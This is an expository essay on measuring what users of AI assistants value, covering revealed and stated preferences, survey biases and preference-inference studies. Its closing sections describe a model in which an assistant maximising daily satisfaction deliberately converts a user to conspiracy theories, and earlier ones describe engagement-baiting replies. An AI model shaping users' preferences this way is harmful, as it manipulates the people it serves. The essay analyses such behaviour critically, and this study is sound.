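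A well-meaning platform can harm users by misreading their behaviour. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest finish it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that somebody takes the bowl away.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user consumes items such as posts or videos one after another. Her thoughtful side gets an average value $v$ from each item while she is still interested, and she stays interested after each item with probability $q$. For each item, she also gives up $W$, the value of whatever else she could be doing. Her impulsive side ignores all of this. With probability $p$, an item triggers her impulsive side and she goes on to the next one, whether or not she still wants to. They call $p$ the "moreishness"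 of the content.

A visit has two phases. While she is interested, she consumes $1/(1-q)$ items on average and gains $v - W$ from each. After that, she stays only as long as her impulsive side keeps her there, for another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and loses $W$ on each. If she visits at all, the expected length of the visit $T$ and her expected benefit $S$ are

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

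Her thoughtful side decides whether to visit. It correctly anticipates what will happen, so she stays away if the expected benefit is negative. With $v = 1.5$ and $W = 1$, the formulas give the following results.

| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
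| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |

Two changes can each lengthen a user's visits from 5 items to 6, though one makes her better off and the other makes her worse off. An A/B test that measured visit length would show the same result for both, even with a larger sample. If the platform can vary only moreishness and picks the version with the longest visits, she gets no benefit from using it. A slight further increase in moreishness would make her quit, which would surprise the company because visits had been getting steadily longer.

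Moreishness isn't always bad. Kleinberg and colleagues also consider content that becomes more valuable as it becomes more moreish. Benefit and engagement can then rise together up to a point, but the version with the longest visits still gives the user no benefit.

If the model is right, a return visit is better evidence than a long one, because the user's thoughtful side decides whether to come back. Even so, a return shows only that the user expects some benefit, not how much. Real people also don't always decide to visit so carefully. In the phone experiment, over 70% of participants said they often or always checked their phones as soon as they woke up.

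An assistant might tempt users the way the next potato chip does, by ending every reply with an offer of a warmer version, a shorter version or a version for the user's mother. Some users would want these. Others would spend half an hour comparing five messages when the second was fine. That half-hour is a loss in the model because Kleinberg and colleagues chose to treat the preferences of the user's thoughtful side as the real ones. Most people would probably agree with them, but a model that treated the impulsive side's preferences as the real ones would fit the behaviour just as well.

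### Discarding suspect choices

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009 a way to keep relying on choices without assuming that every choice is sound. They describe each decision by the options and by the surrounding conditions, such as the default or the time of day, that may affect the choice but shouldn't affect what is good for the person. Their method has two steps:

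1. Discard choices made under conditions that are known to mislead, for example when evidence from psychology shows that people misunderstood the options.
2. Rank X above Y only if, in all the remaining choices, the person never picks Y when X is available.

Suppose the sister faces three pairs of options under three sets of conditions.

| When she chooses | DRAFT or ASK | DRAFT or TIPS | ASK or TIPS |
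|---|---|---|---|
| In the settings menu, a day ahead | ASK | DRAFT | ASK |
| Late at night, DRAFT preselected | DRAFT | DRAFT | ASK |
| At lunch, ASK preselected | ASK | DRAFT | ASK |

The method ranks DRAFT and ASK above TIPS, and this result is reliable because her choices were consistent. But the method can't rank DRAFT against ASK, which is the comparison the company wanted.

Gaps like this in the ranking will be common. If a person has a 90% chance of picking the same option from a pair under any one set of conditions, and her choices are independent, she has only about a 35% chance of picking it under all ten sets. More data makes gaps more common, because a single contrary choice removes a pair from the ranking. Leaving those pairs unranked avoids claiming more than the choices show, but a company still has to choose one version to release.

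The company can get a ranking by discarding more of her choices. If it drops the late-night choice because she was tired and the default influenced her, ASK wins. But it could instead drop the other two, arguing that they were only good intentions and that the late-night choice was the only one she made with the message in front of her. Then DRAFT wins. Both arguments are plausible, and the ranking depends on which one the company accepts.

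Outside evidence can sometimes show whether a choice reflects what a user values. If a test shows that users misread a button, evaluators shouldn't count clicks on it as evidence of what they value. Temptation is harder to rule out, because someone who reaches for another chip knows what they are choosing. A company that earns more from long conversations also has a financial incentive to treat late-night choices as reliable evidence. It should at least publish its rule for discarding choices before it looks at the results, for the same reason that it should define its groups of product changes in advance. Users could decide which of their own choices were mistakes, but the evidence would then include their judgments as well as their choices.

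### One pattern of behaviour, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this dependence on outside judgement is unavoidable, however much behaviour an observer sees. Their argument starts by describing a person with two unknowns. One is a reward function $R$, which represents her goals. The other is a planner $p$, the procedure that turns goals into actions, including all her biases and lapses. Together they produce her behaviour $\pi$:

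$$p(R) = \pi$$

They then assume that the observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation. He still has to infer both her goal and the planner that turns it into behaviour. Her behaviour alone can't rule out any goal, because for every goal some planner would produce the same behaviour, if only by ignoring the goal.

Suppose a user always asks the assistant for drafts. At least four descriptions fit.

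| Her goal | Her decision procedure |
|---|---|
| To delegate her messages | She picks what she wants |
| To become independent and write her own | She gives in whenever a draft is on offer |
| None | She asks for drafts whatever her goals are |
| To avoid drafts above all | She always picks what she wants least |

All four predict the same requests, but an assistant should write the draft for the delegator and should probably coach the user who wants independence. If she turns drafts off in the settings one evening, she may want independence, or she may be a delegator who felt guilty for a moment. No further behaviour can rule out the guilt explanation, because a planner can include guilt on exactly the evenings when she turns drafts off.

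Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair of planner and goal that generates her behaviour must contain roughly as much information as the behaviour itself. Three absurd pairs contain hardly any more:

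- a planner that ignores goals, paired with no goal;
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, paired with a goal that rewards whatever she does;
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, paired with a goal that penalises whatever she does.

These pairs are therefore among the simplest possible. The one that rewards whatever she does is revealed preference taken literally, with no room for mistakes. Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a sensible pair from one in which she wants the opposite and always aims to fail, because reversing both signs barely lengthens the program.

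The last step is to show that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones, which they only conjecture. They reason that a sensible account of a person has to record how strong each of her biases is in each situation, and that people disagree about what counts as a bias. This seems right. A description of the user who wants independence has to include when she gives in and to what, so it is longer than a description of the delegator. But even without the conjecture, a preference for simplicity would at best leave the sensible pair tied with absurd ones.

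In principle, an assistant's loss could be large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, some goal compatible with the person's behaviour would make its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

### How far modest assumptions go

People routinely infer one another's goals and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond behaviour and simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann reach the same conclusion. They call these assumptions normative and hope that a small set, with enough data, would be sufficient to infer people's goals. For example, assuming that people get what they want more often than chance would predict rules out a user who always picks what she wants least.

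The experiment with preselected options shows how much one further assumption can do. Suppose the log-odds of choosing DRAFT are the sum of a steady leaning $d$ towards it and a push $b$ from the default, with the same strength in either direction:

$$\ln\frac{0.80}{0.20} = d + b = 1.39, \qquad \ln\frac{0.40}{0.60} = d - b = -0.41$$

This gives $d \approx 0.49$ and $b \approx 0.90$. Without a default, about 62% of users would choose DRAFT. The company has separated the effect of the default from everything else using a mild assumption.

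But "everything else" includes temptation. If drafts tempt users whichever option the company preselects, that temptation is part of $d$, and no experiment on defaults will remove it. The company can at least calculate how strong the temptation would have to be to reverse the answer. Users would on balance prefer ASK if the temptation were more than 0.49, which is enough by itself to move an evenly divided group to 62% for DRAFT. Evaluators of surrogate endpoints make a similar calculation when they ask how weak a relationship would have to be to change a decision.

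Despite the impossibility result, in practice choices are still useful evidence of what users value. If someone asks for a train timetable, every reasonable assumption about human error leads to the same conclusion about what they want. But two reasonable assumptions lead to opposite conclusions about a user who keeps asking for drafts of personal messages, and the company most needs help with this kind of request.

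### Someone who is still learning

Many methods for inferring goals assume that the person already acts nearly as well as she can. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. In their model, a person repeatedly chooses an action, sees how good it was and improves. An observer tries to infer what she values from her actions, without seeing her rewards. How much the observer can infer depends on how the person learns.

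Suppose first that she has "no regret", meaning that her average shortfall from the best single action shrinks to zero over time. The observer can then find a best action by guessing that it is whatever she did last. His total loss from following these guesses exceeds hers by at most 1, where 1 is the largest possible loss in a round. But he can't learn how she values the other actions. If she always chooses DRAFT, she has no regret whether she thinks ASK is worthless or just as good. An evaluator who knew only this couldn't tell how much she would lose if the company removed DRAFT.

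The observer can learn more from someone who keeps making mistakes of the right kind. Suppose her estimates of the rewards become accurate, but she still chooses with some randomness, so that her probability of taking action $a$ is proportional to $e^{\beta R(a)}$. Better actions are then more likely, and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks them. The observer can work backwards from how often she takes each action:

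$$R(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln(\text{frequency of } a) + \text{constant}$$

If she chooses DRAFT 60% of the time, ASK 30% and TIPS 10%, and $\beta$ is 1, then DRAFT is worth 0.69 more to her than ASK and 1.79 more than TIPS. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this method's average error shrinks towards zero if her own estimates improve fast enough and she keeps trying every option.

This is progress because it covers users who don't yet know what they like, but it still requires an assumption about her planner. The observer has to know $\beta$, since with a $\beta$ of 2 the same frequencies would imply differences half as large. Her errors also have to be random around the truth. A user who wants independence but always gives in would look like someone who had learned that drafts were best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning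 and leave better models to future work.

Both results also require many rounds with quick feedback. Someone learning which films she likes has both, since she can watch one every week and knows by the end whether she enjoyed it. But the sister writes this message only once, and her brother may not answer for weeks.

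## Asking users what they value

When a user has made too few choices to show what she wants, a company can ask her. Economists call her answer a stated preference and have three main ways of collecting one.

On a rating scale, people score how good or how important something is, say from 0 to 100. In contingent valuation, researchers ask people what they would pay for something that nobody sells, such as a cleaner river. The question can be open ("What is the most you would pay?") or a yes-or-no question about a stated price. In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between described options that differ in several features, usually including price.

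Suppose a company describes pairs of imaginary assistants to its users. The usual model gives each assistant a utility and assumes that users tend to pick the higher one:

$$U = \beta\,\text{ASK} - \gamma\,\text{errors} - \lambda\,\text{price}, \qquad P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(U_A-U_B)}}$$

Here ASK is 1 if the assistant asks questions before it drafts, errors are mistakes per hundred replies, and the price is in dollars a month. If we estimate $\beta = 0.6$ and $\lambda = 0.05$ from the choices, asking first is worth 0.6/0.05 = $12 a month.

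### What only a question can reach

People's choices show their preferences only among the options they have. Someone who will never visit Alaska may still mind an oil spill there, but her loss doesn't appear in hotel bookings or fish sales. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to decide whether polluters should pay for such losses, and asked a panel of experts whether surveys could measure them. In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) observed that these losses leave almost no "behavioral trail", and knew of no method other than surveys that could estimate them.

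Users' choices of assistant often don't show what they value. A user can't choose an assistant that disagrees with her more if no company sells one, and her subscription doesn't show whether she minds that the same assistant flatters other people.

Even real choices can be hard to interpret. Economists estimate the value of a longer life from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, object that the people who take these jobs are not typical, and that the method requires them to weigh small changes in the risk of death, which people do badly. The researchers instead gave Americans pairs of complete life stories, with randomly varied incomes, ages at death and working conditions, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves, a choice nobody could make in reality. The main analysis covers 29,748 choices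 by 2,907 people.

Questions also let people judge their own habits. In the phone experiment, many participants said they used their phones too much, an opinion that screen-time records could not have captured. Asking is the most direct way to find out whether retention reflects what users would endorse.

### Saying yes and paying

When a survey asks people what they would pay for something, their answers can be inaccurate because they don't actually have to pay. Economists call this error hypothetical bias. They measure it by asking some people what they would pay, giving others a real chance to pay, and comparing the results.

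Arrow and colleagues describe one such experiment, about keeping enough water in two Montana rivers where rare fish spawn. People were more willing to contribute when the contribution was hypothetical. But the hypothetical donors named amounts similar to what actual donors gave, so the survey mainly overstated how many people would contribute. Another study compared people's stated and actual purchases of strawberries. A re-analysis found that the survey tended to overstate demand, sometimes by as much as 50%.

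Kanya (2019) reviewed 159 comparisons of hypothetical and real payments from 50 papers. On average, the hypothetical payment was 3.2 times the real one, but the ratio ranged from 0.7 to 11.8. A meta-analysis of the ratios gave 1.79 (confidence interval 1.56 to 2.04). The studies varied so much that neither figure is safe to use as a standard correction.

The design of a survey affects the size of the bias. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, analysed 131 studies and found less bias in choice experiments. Three additions also reduced it: warning people that respondents tend to exaggerate (known as cheap talk), persuading them that their answers will have consequences, and asking afterwards how certain they are. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, found that the warning works better when the bias is larger, which may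 explain why some studies had found it useless.

A company comparing two versions of an assistant can tolerate some exaggeration in users' answers. If users double every figure, the better version still ranks first. Arrow and colleagues note that market researchers, who can check their forecasts against later sales, have found surveys better at estimating relative demand than absolute demand.

The ranking fails if people exaggerate more about some qualities than others. Suppose users say they would pay $10 a month for an assistant that challenges their opinions and $9 for a faster one. If they triple the first figure because wanting to be challenged sounds admirable, and inflate the second by only a fifth, the true values are $3.33 and $7.50.

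### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

A survey can also fail if the answers don't vary with the amount of the good on offer. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, tested this at two shopping malls near Atlanta. They told people that migrating birds were dying in ponds of waste oil and asked what they would pay for rules requiring covers on the ponds. Three versions of the questionnaire differed only in the number of birds the covers would save each year.

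| Birds saved each year | People | Mean payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 |

Increasing the number of birds a hundredfold raised the average payment by 10%. In a second experiment, on oil spills, people offered an average of $144 to reduce damage from small spills, but $95 to reduce damage from spills of all sizes.

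One explanation is that people were expressing support for a good cause, or paying for the "warm glow" of giving, largely regardless of the number of birds. Critics of the study blamed the questionnaire. It described 2,000 birds as much less than 1% of the population and 200,000 as about 2%, so people could reasonably have treated both as small. The samples were also too small to rule out a modest increase, though even that would be strange if people valued the birds themselves.

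Exxon paid for the research after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* spill, when it expected the government to use contingent valuation against it. One of the researchers later wrote that the company had not influenced the choice of topics or the methods. The results deserve scrutiny because of the funding, but the numbers are simple and the researchers published their questionnaires.

Companies could run the same test on their own surveys by telling three random groups of users about a new version that prevents serious errors in health answers. One group would be told it prevents one error per thousand answers, another five and the third nine, and each would be asked what the improvement is worth. If all three groups give the same figure, the survey has measured approval of accuracy, and the company shouldn't use it to decide how much speed to give up for fewer errors.

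### The NOAA panel and its critics

Arrow and colleagues took these failures seriously. Nobody could check the value of an unvisited coastline against an outside fact, so they thought a survey's answers must at least be consistent with each other. They wanted random samples of the population, preferably interviewed in person. Respondents should vote on a programme at a stated cost, as in a referendum, with an option not to answer. The survey should describe the programme accurately, remind respondents of their budgets and of similar undamaged places, and ask why they voted as they did. When in doubt, designers should choose the option that gave a lower value.

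The panel would call a survey's findings unreliable if any of these problems occurred:

- many people refused to take part or to answer the main question;
- the answers did not respond adequately to the size of the damage;
- respondents did not understand the task;
- they did not believe that the site would fully recover, as the survey described;
- they did not explain their votes by the programme's cost or value.

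A survey that largely met the panel's conditions could be reliable enough "to be the starting point of a judicial process", in which the court would also hear other evidence. Surveys of an assistant's users can sensibly be treated the same way, as useful evidence about a new version that doesn't settle whether to release it.

The economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman argued that few studies had tested sensitivity to scope on separate groups, apart from those by Exxon's researchers and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, a reply to the critics, reports more than 30 such tests. Defenders also checked individual conditions. In *Referendum Design and Contingent Valuation*, Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1995) added an option not to vote and found that it changed neither the balance of votes nor the estimated values.

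The referendum format has a problem of its own. If $P(b)$ is the share of people who would say yes at price $b$, average willingness to pay is the area under that curve:

$$\text{mean} = \int_0^\infty P(b)\,db$$

In the oil-spill experiment, 34% of people said yes when the price was $1,000, the highest price offered. Only 3% named $1,000 or more when the question was open-ended. If the share saying yes falls as the price rises, the yes-or-no answers imply a mean of at least 0.34 × 1,000 = $340. If the same 34% would also pay $2,000, the mean rises by another $340. No one was offered a price above $1,000, so the estimated mean depends on where the analyst cuts off the curve of yes answers. Many researchers had adopted newer statistical estimators partly to avoid this problem, but Parsons and Myers (2016), in *Fat tails and truncated bids in contingent valuation*, show that these estimators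 do not remove it.

Critics have shown that the method can fail badly, though defenders have shown that it doesn't always. Each survey therefore needs its own tests of scope and understanding, even if other surveys have produced good results.

### What people say they want from an assistant

Researchers can use AI assistants to compare what people say they value with how they behave, on a large scale. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) did this in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants first rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity in an AI's replies. They then held about six conversations each. Up to four models answered the same opening message, and the participant scored every reply from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 replies from 21 models.

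Length, which the survey had not asked about, had the strongest association with the scores. Among replies to the same message, those one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on average, after adjusting for other features and for which model wrote the reply. Phrases urging caution made almost no difference, although participants had rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average.

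Chen and colleagues tested whether people know what they want by measuring seven qualities in three ways. For each quality, they checked whether people who gave it higher priority also rewarded it more.

| Measure of the quality | Extra points associated with higher priority (standard error) |
|---|---|
| One text feature chosen to match the survey question | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Twelve text features, weighted to predict how people perceived replies | 0.33 (0.14) |
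| How other participants perceived the model that wrote the reply | 0.85 (0.23) |

The text features were often poor measures. The factuality feature, for example, counted numbers and capitalised words, and had almost no association with how factual people found a reply. When the researchers used other people's perceptions instead, stated priorities did match the scores. This match disappeared when they paired each priority with perceptions of a different quality, which shows that it was specific to each quality.

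The match is still weak, since 0.85 points is small compared with the 5.6 for length. It may also be partly due to averaging, because combining many people's perceptions gives a steadier measure than counting words in one reply. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and they added the comparison after writing their analysis plan. But the first row of the table alone would have made the participants' self-knowledge look much worse.

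Specific requests were more informative about length than general priorities were. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. A company deciding how long its replies should be would learn more by asking users about length than about "helpfulness".

None of this helped much in predicting individual choices. A model that ignored personal information correctly predicted which of two replies a participant preferred 65.8% of the time. Adding personal information raised this by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better general model, still without personal information, raised it by 1.11. Abdel Haq and colleagues found something similar with life stories. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, but telling it about the person's circumstances and attitudes did not meaningfully improve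 its predictions.

Users don't all want the same thing. In the PRISM data, the weight people gave to length averaged 0.23 on a standardised scale, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If those weights follow a normal distribution, about one person in eleven preferred shorter replies, other things being equal. Six conversations per person were too few to identify them. The participants were also paid volunteers in short sessions with older models, so a company with years of conversations might learn more about each user.

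### Stating or showing

PRISM participants did not know that anyone would use their stated priorities to predict their scores. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, gave people a reason to describe their preferences well. Their 267 American participants made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar problems. The agent's choices could determine their bonus. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves, without knowing that the researchers would compare these with the agent's.

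One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 was given a person's earlier choices and correctly predicted 74% of the new ones. Another was given the written instructions and predicted 71%. A third, given no information about the person, predicted 65%, so the earlier choices raised accuracy by about nine percentage points and the instructions by about six.

Two informative earlier choices were enough to predict people's decisions as well as their instructions did. Easy choices didn't work because nearly everyone answers them the same way. The informative ones involved lotteries of similar value or tested for a well-known inconsistency. For example, some people prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. People who showed more of these inconsistencies were harder to predict by either method, especially from their instructions.

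The problem was largely that people had trouble describing their preferences. Someone may have a consistent attitude to risk but be unable to explain it in two sentences. When Claude wrote the instructions from the same 13 choices, another copy of Claude that saw only those instructions predicted 73% of the new choices. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, while people's averaged 239.

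People were also poor judges of which method suited them. Giving the agent their earlier choices worked better for 46% of participants, giving it instructions worked better for 28%, and the rest were tied. When asked which to give the agent, 56% of those without a tie picked the better one, which was not significantly more than chance. Developers made a similar mistake when they believed that AI had sped them up but it had slowed them down.

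The comparison favours choices in one respect, because it treats later choices as the right answer. If a participant wrote "avoid big risks" and then gambled, the experiment counts her instructions as wrong. That is reasonable for small lotteries, where few people have principles they fail to live up to. It would be less reasonable for a user who tells an assistant to make her write her own messages and then asks it for a draft.

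### Preferences that form during the questions

Both studies assume that a person has a preference before anyone asks about it. Many psychologists think people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever information they have at the time. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, apply this view to shopping assistants. They distinguish features a shopper can judge immediately, such as price, from those she can judge only after seeing examples and those she can judge only after an explanation.

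The same differences arise with the sister's message. She can probably say at once whether it should be short. She may not know how warm she wants it to sound until she reads two versions. And she may have no view on "I'm sorry you felt hurt" until someone explains that many people don't hear it as an apology.

In a small study, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People stated a preference 85% of the time after examples and 75% of the time after explanations. These results show that people could answer with this help, but not that they would stand by their answers.

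The researchers then built CoShop, a benchmark in which a language model plays a shopper who starts with few preferences. An AI agent talks with the shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items, and the shopper picks one. The right answer is an item that a real customer bought or rated highly. The shopper can base the choice on a feature only after the agent has raised it in a suitable way.

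None of the five models tested led the shopper to the right item more than 56% of the time in any of the three catalogues (clothes, films and books). Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received the full list of preferences, but the shopper ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time after a conversation. The models asked many questions and showed examples, but hardly ever explained technical features. Sometimes the right item was among the five items shown, but the shopper didn't recognise it.

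Newer models may do better, but an overly cooperative simulated user can also inflate a score. In the study, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 27.7% to 57.0% when questions alone could reveal every preference.

CoShop adopts only part of the constructed view. Its shopper discovers new features to care about, but the right item is fixed from the start, and her preferences never change once formed. A real shopper might have wanted a different sweater if the agent had shown her different examples. In that case, she had no earlier preference for the survey to recover, and a measure that assumes she did will count the effect of the examples as her preference.

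An evaluator can check whether an explanation influences users' answers by giving randomly assigned groups different but equally accurate explanations before asking them the same question. If the groups' answers agree, the answers probably reflect stable values. If the answers differ depending on the explanation, the evaluator should report the preferences for each explanation separately, because an average across the groups would not describe anyone in particular.

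### When words and choices disagree

Suppose a user says she wants to write her own messages but keeps asking for drafts. Before looking for an explanation, an evaluator should work out how much disagreement chance alone would produce. When Abdel Haq and colleagues showed people the same pair of lives again about four weeks later, they made the same choice 74% of the time. That is what one would expect if people answered at random 30% of the time and otherwise followed a fixed preference. They would then choose what they preferred with probability 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85, and two of their choices would agree with probability

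$$0.85^2 + 0.15^2 \approx 0.74$$

So even a perfect record of what these people wanted would not match 15% of their choices. This share will differ for other decisions, but evaluators can measure it by repeating some of the questions.

A larger gap could have several causes, which predict different things.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| She doesn't know what drives her choices | A description based on her past choices predicts new ones better than her own description does |
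| The measure doesn't match what she meant | The gap shrinks when evaluators measure the quality as people perceive it |
| What she wants depends on the situation | Her choices differ between kinds of request but agree within each kind |
| She disapproves of her own habits | After seeing her record, she stands by her words and gives something up to change |

Ellis and Huang's result with Claude's instructions fits the first cause, but it would also fit a person who understands her choices and writes a hasty note. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing her Claude's description and asking whether she recognises herself in it. The PRISM analysis supports the second cause, though a stronger test would have independent readers judge each reply for factuality or safety without seeing the scores. The analysis also supports the third cause, because length counted for more when people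 wrote long messages or discussed controversial topics, so no single weight on length could describe what a person wanted in every conversation.

Neither study tested the fourth cause, which matters most for deciding whether an assistant serves its users. If what a user says she values reflects a considered judgement against her habits, an assistant trained on her choices will get better at giving her what she wishes she didn't want. Her data would look the same as that of someone with poor self-knowledge.

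Asking a user again what she values is a weak test, because people may repeat whatever sounds better. A commitment is more convincing if she has to give something up for it, as phone users did when they gave up money to keep the limits they had set on their apps. A company could offer a setting that makes the assistant coach her instead of drafting her messages, and that she can switch off only with a day's notice. If she turns it on and keeps it on through several difficult messages, there is good reason to believe what she said. If she never turns it on, she may not have meant it, or she may have given in again to the temptation to let the assistant write for her.

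Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to what people say as well as what they choose, so surveys help only if people usually mean what they say. This assumption is fairly modest, and an evaluator who rejects it has to explain why a user's request for a draft should count as more sincere than a survey answer.

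## Judging an assistant that changes what its users want

Surveys, choices and ratings record what users want at the time, but an assistant they talk to every day may change what they want. If the sister's satisfaction with the messages it writes for her rises from 6 to 8 out of 10 over a year, the assistant may have become better at meeting her original preferences, or her preferences may have shifted toward the kind of messages it writes.

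Let $u_0$ be her original standard and $u_1$ her standard a year later, and let $x_0$ and $x_1$ be the messages she got at each time. The rise in her rating has two parts:

$$u_1(x_1) - u_0(x_0) = \underbrace{[u_0(x_1) - u_0(x_0)]}_{\text{better by her original standard}} + \underbrace{[u_1(x_1) - u_0(x_1)]}_{\text{change in her standard}}$$

Suppose the new messages deserve only 5 by her original standard. Then the messages got 1 point worse, while her standard moved 3 points in their favour. Her ratings show only the net rise of 2 points, because she no longer has the old standard when she reads the new messages. The change in her standard may be good, if she has learned that short, plain messages work best, or bad, if the assistant has persuaded her that everything was her brother's fault and she now enjoys angry messages.

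### An addictive drug in free supply

Philosophers have a test case for this problem. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) imagines that someone injects you with an addictive drug. From then on, you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire becomes painful only if you don't satisfy it within an hour, and you always have plenty of the drug. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful. You would have preferred not to become an addict, and you always mildly regret having become one.

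Suppose each satisfied morning desire counts for +10 and the unsatisfied wish to be free of the drug counts for −3 a day. The drug then adds 7 points a day, or 2,555 a year. Any theory that measures how well a life goes by adding up satisfied desires implies that the injection benefited you, which Parfit finds implausible. A company's records of such a user would look excellent, since she returns every day, always gets what she asks for, and would pay a lot to keep her access.

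One repair is to ignore desires that people would rather not have. But someone in great pain would also rather not have the desire for it to stop, so the repaired theory implies that pain can't be bad for her. An evaluator who ignored every unwanted desire would also wrongly ignore a frightened user's desire for reassurance if she wished she didn't need it.

Parfit prefers to count only global preferences, which are about your whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. Counting only these gives the right answer about addiction, because the drug doesn't change how you view your life, and you would reject addiction both before and after the first injection. If the drug also removed your regret, your later global preference would favour it, and only your earlier self would object.

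### A model of changing preferences

The formula for a policy's value treats $\theta$, which determines what counts as good for the user, as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let $\theta$ change. At each step the user is in a cognitive state $\theta_t$, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The assistant's action $a_t$ affects both her situation and her next cognitive state, with probabilities

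$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Each $\theta$ has its own reward function, $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, so the same event can be good according to one $\theta$ and bad according to another. If no single policy is best according to every $\theta$ the user could reach, the evaluator has to choose which reward functions count. More data won't remove the need to choose, because it remains even when the evaluator knows every reward function exactly.

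In their main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob currently values each showing at −100. After one showing, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and values each at +100, but he returns to normal if the showings stop. If doing nothing is worth zero, three days of conspiracy theories are scored as follows.

| Who judges | Total value |
|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 |
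| Bob as he is at the end | +300 |
| Bob as he is at the start of each day | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 |

An assistant that maximises his satisfaction day by day will therefore convert him if it plans at least three days ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases where there are two reward functions and the user can change permanently from one to the other. If the user's average reward after the change can be higher than it could ever be without it, an assistant that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

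### Which self should judge

Judging the assistant by the user's earlier self protects Bob, but it fails for Derek, whom Carroll and colleagues adapt from another of Parfit's examples. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he never gets round to it. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry. He finds that he hates it, which is scored at −10 a day, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because only his original ambition counts. The earlier self can also be the one in trouble, as when a therapy chatbot learns a user's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot will go on supporting those patterns after he has begun to doubt them.

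Judging by the later self lets Derek change his mind, but it also rewards an assistant for turning him into someone who is easy to please. Heathwood's *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* describes an eccentric billionaire who offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which you want. You can never go back, but a pill will gradually make you want all of it and stop missing your old life. Afterwards you would be content, perhaps more so than in a good life with ordinary disappointments. Most people would still refuse, and few would think the billionaire had helped them by secretly giving them the pill.

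An evaluator could count both selves. Adding up their verdicts approves of the addictive drug, and of converting Bob. Requiring them to agree is safer. Carroll and colleagues propose that an assistant should act only if every reachable self would consider the result at least as good as if the assistant had done nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{nothing}}\left[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right] \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

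This rule protects Bob, but it also blocks a good fitness coach. Suppose a man dreads exercise, comes to love it once a coach gets him started, and dreads it again whenever the coach stops. The numbers describing him could be identical to Bob's, so a rule that uses only those numbers must treat the coach and the conspiracy theories the same way. Most people would want to treat them differently, but they would need a reason from outside the model.

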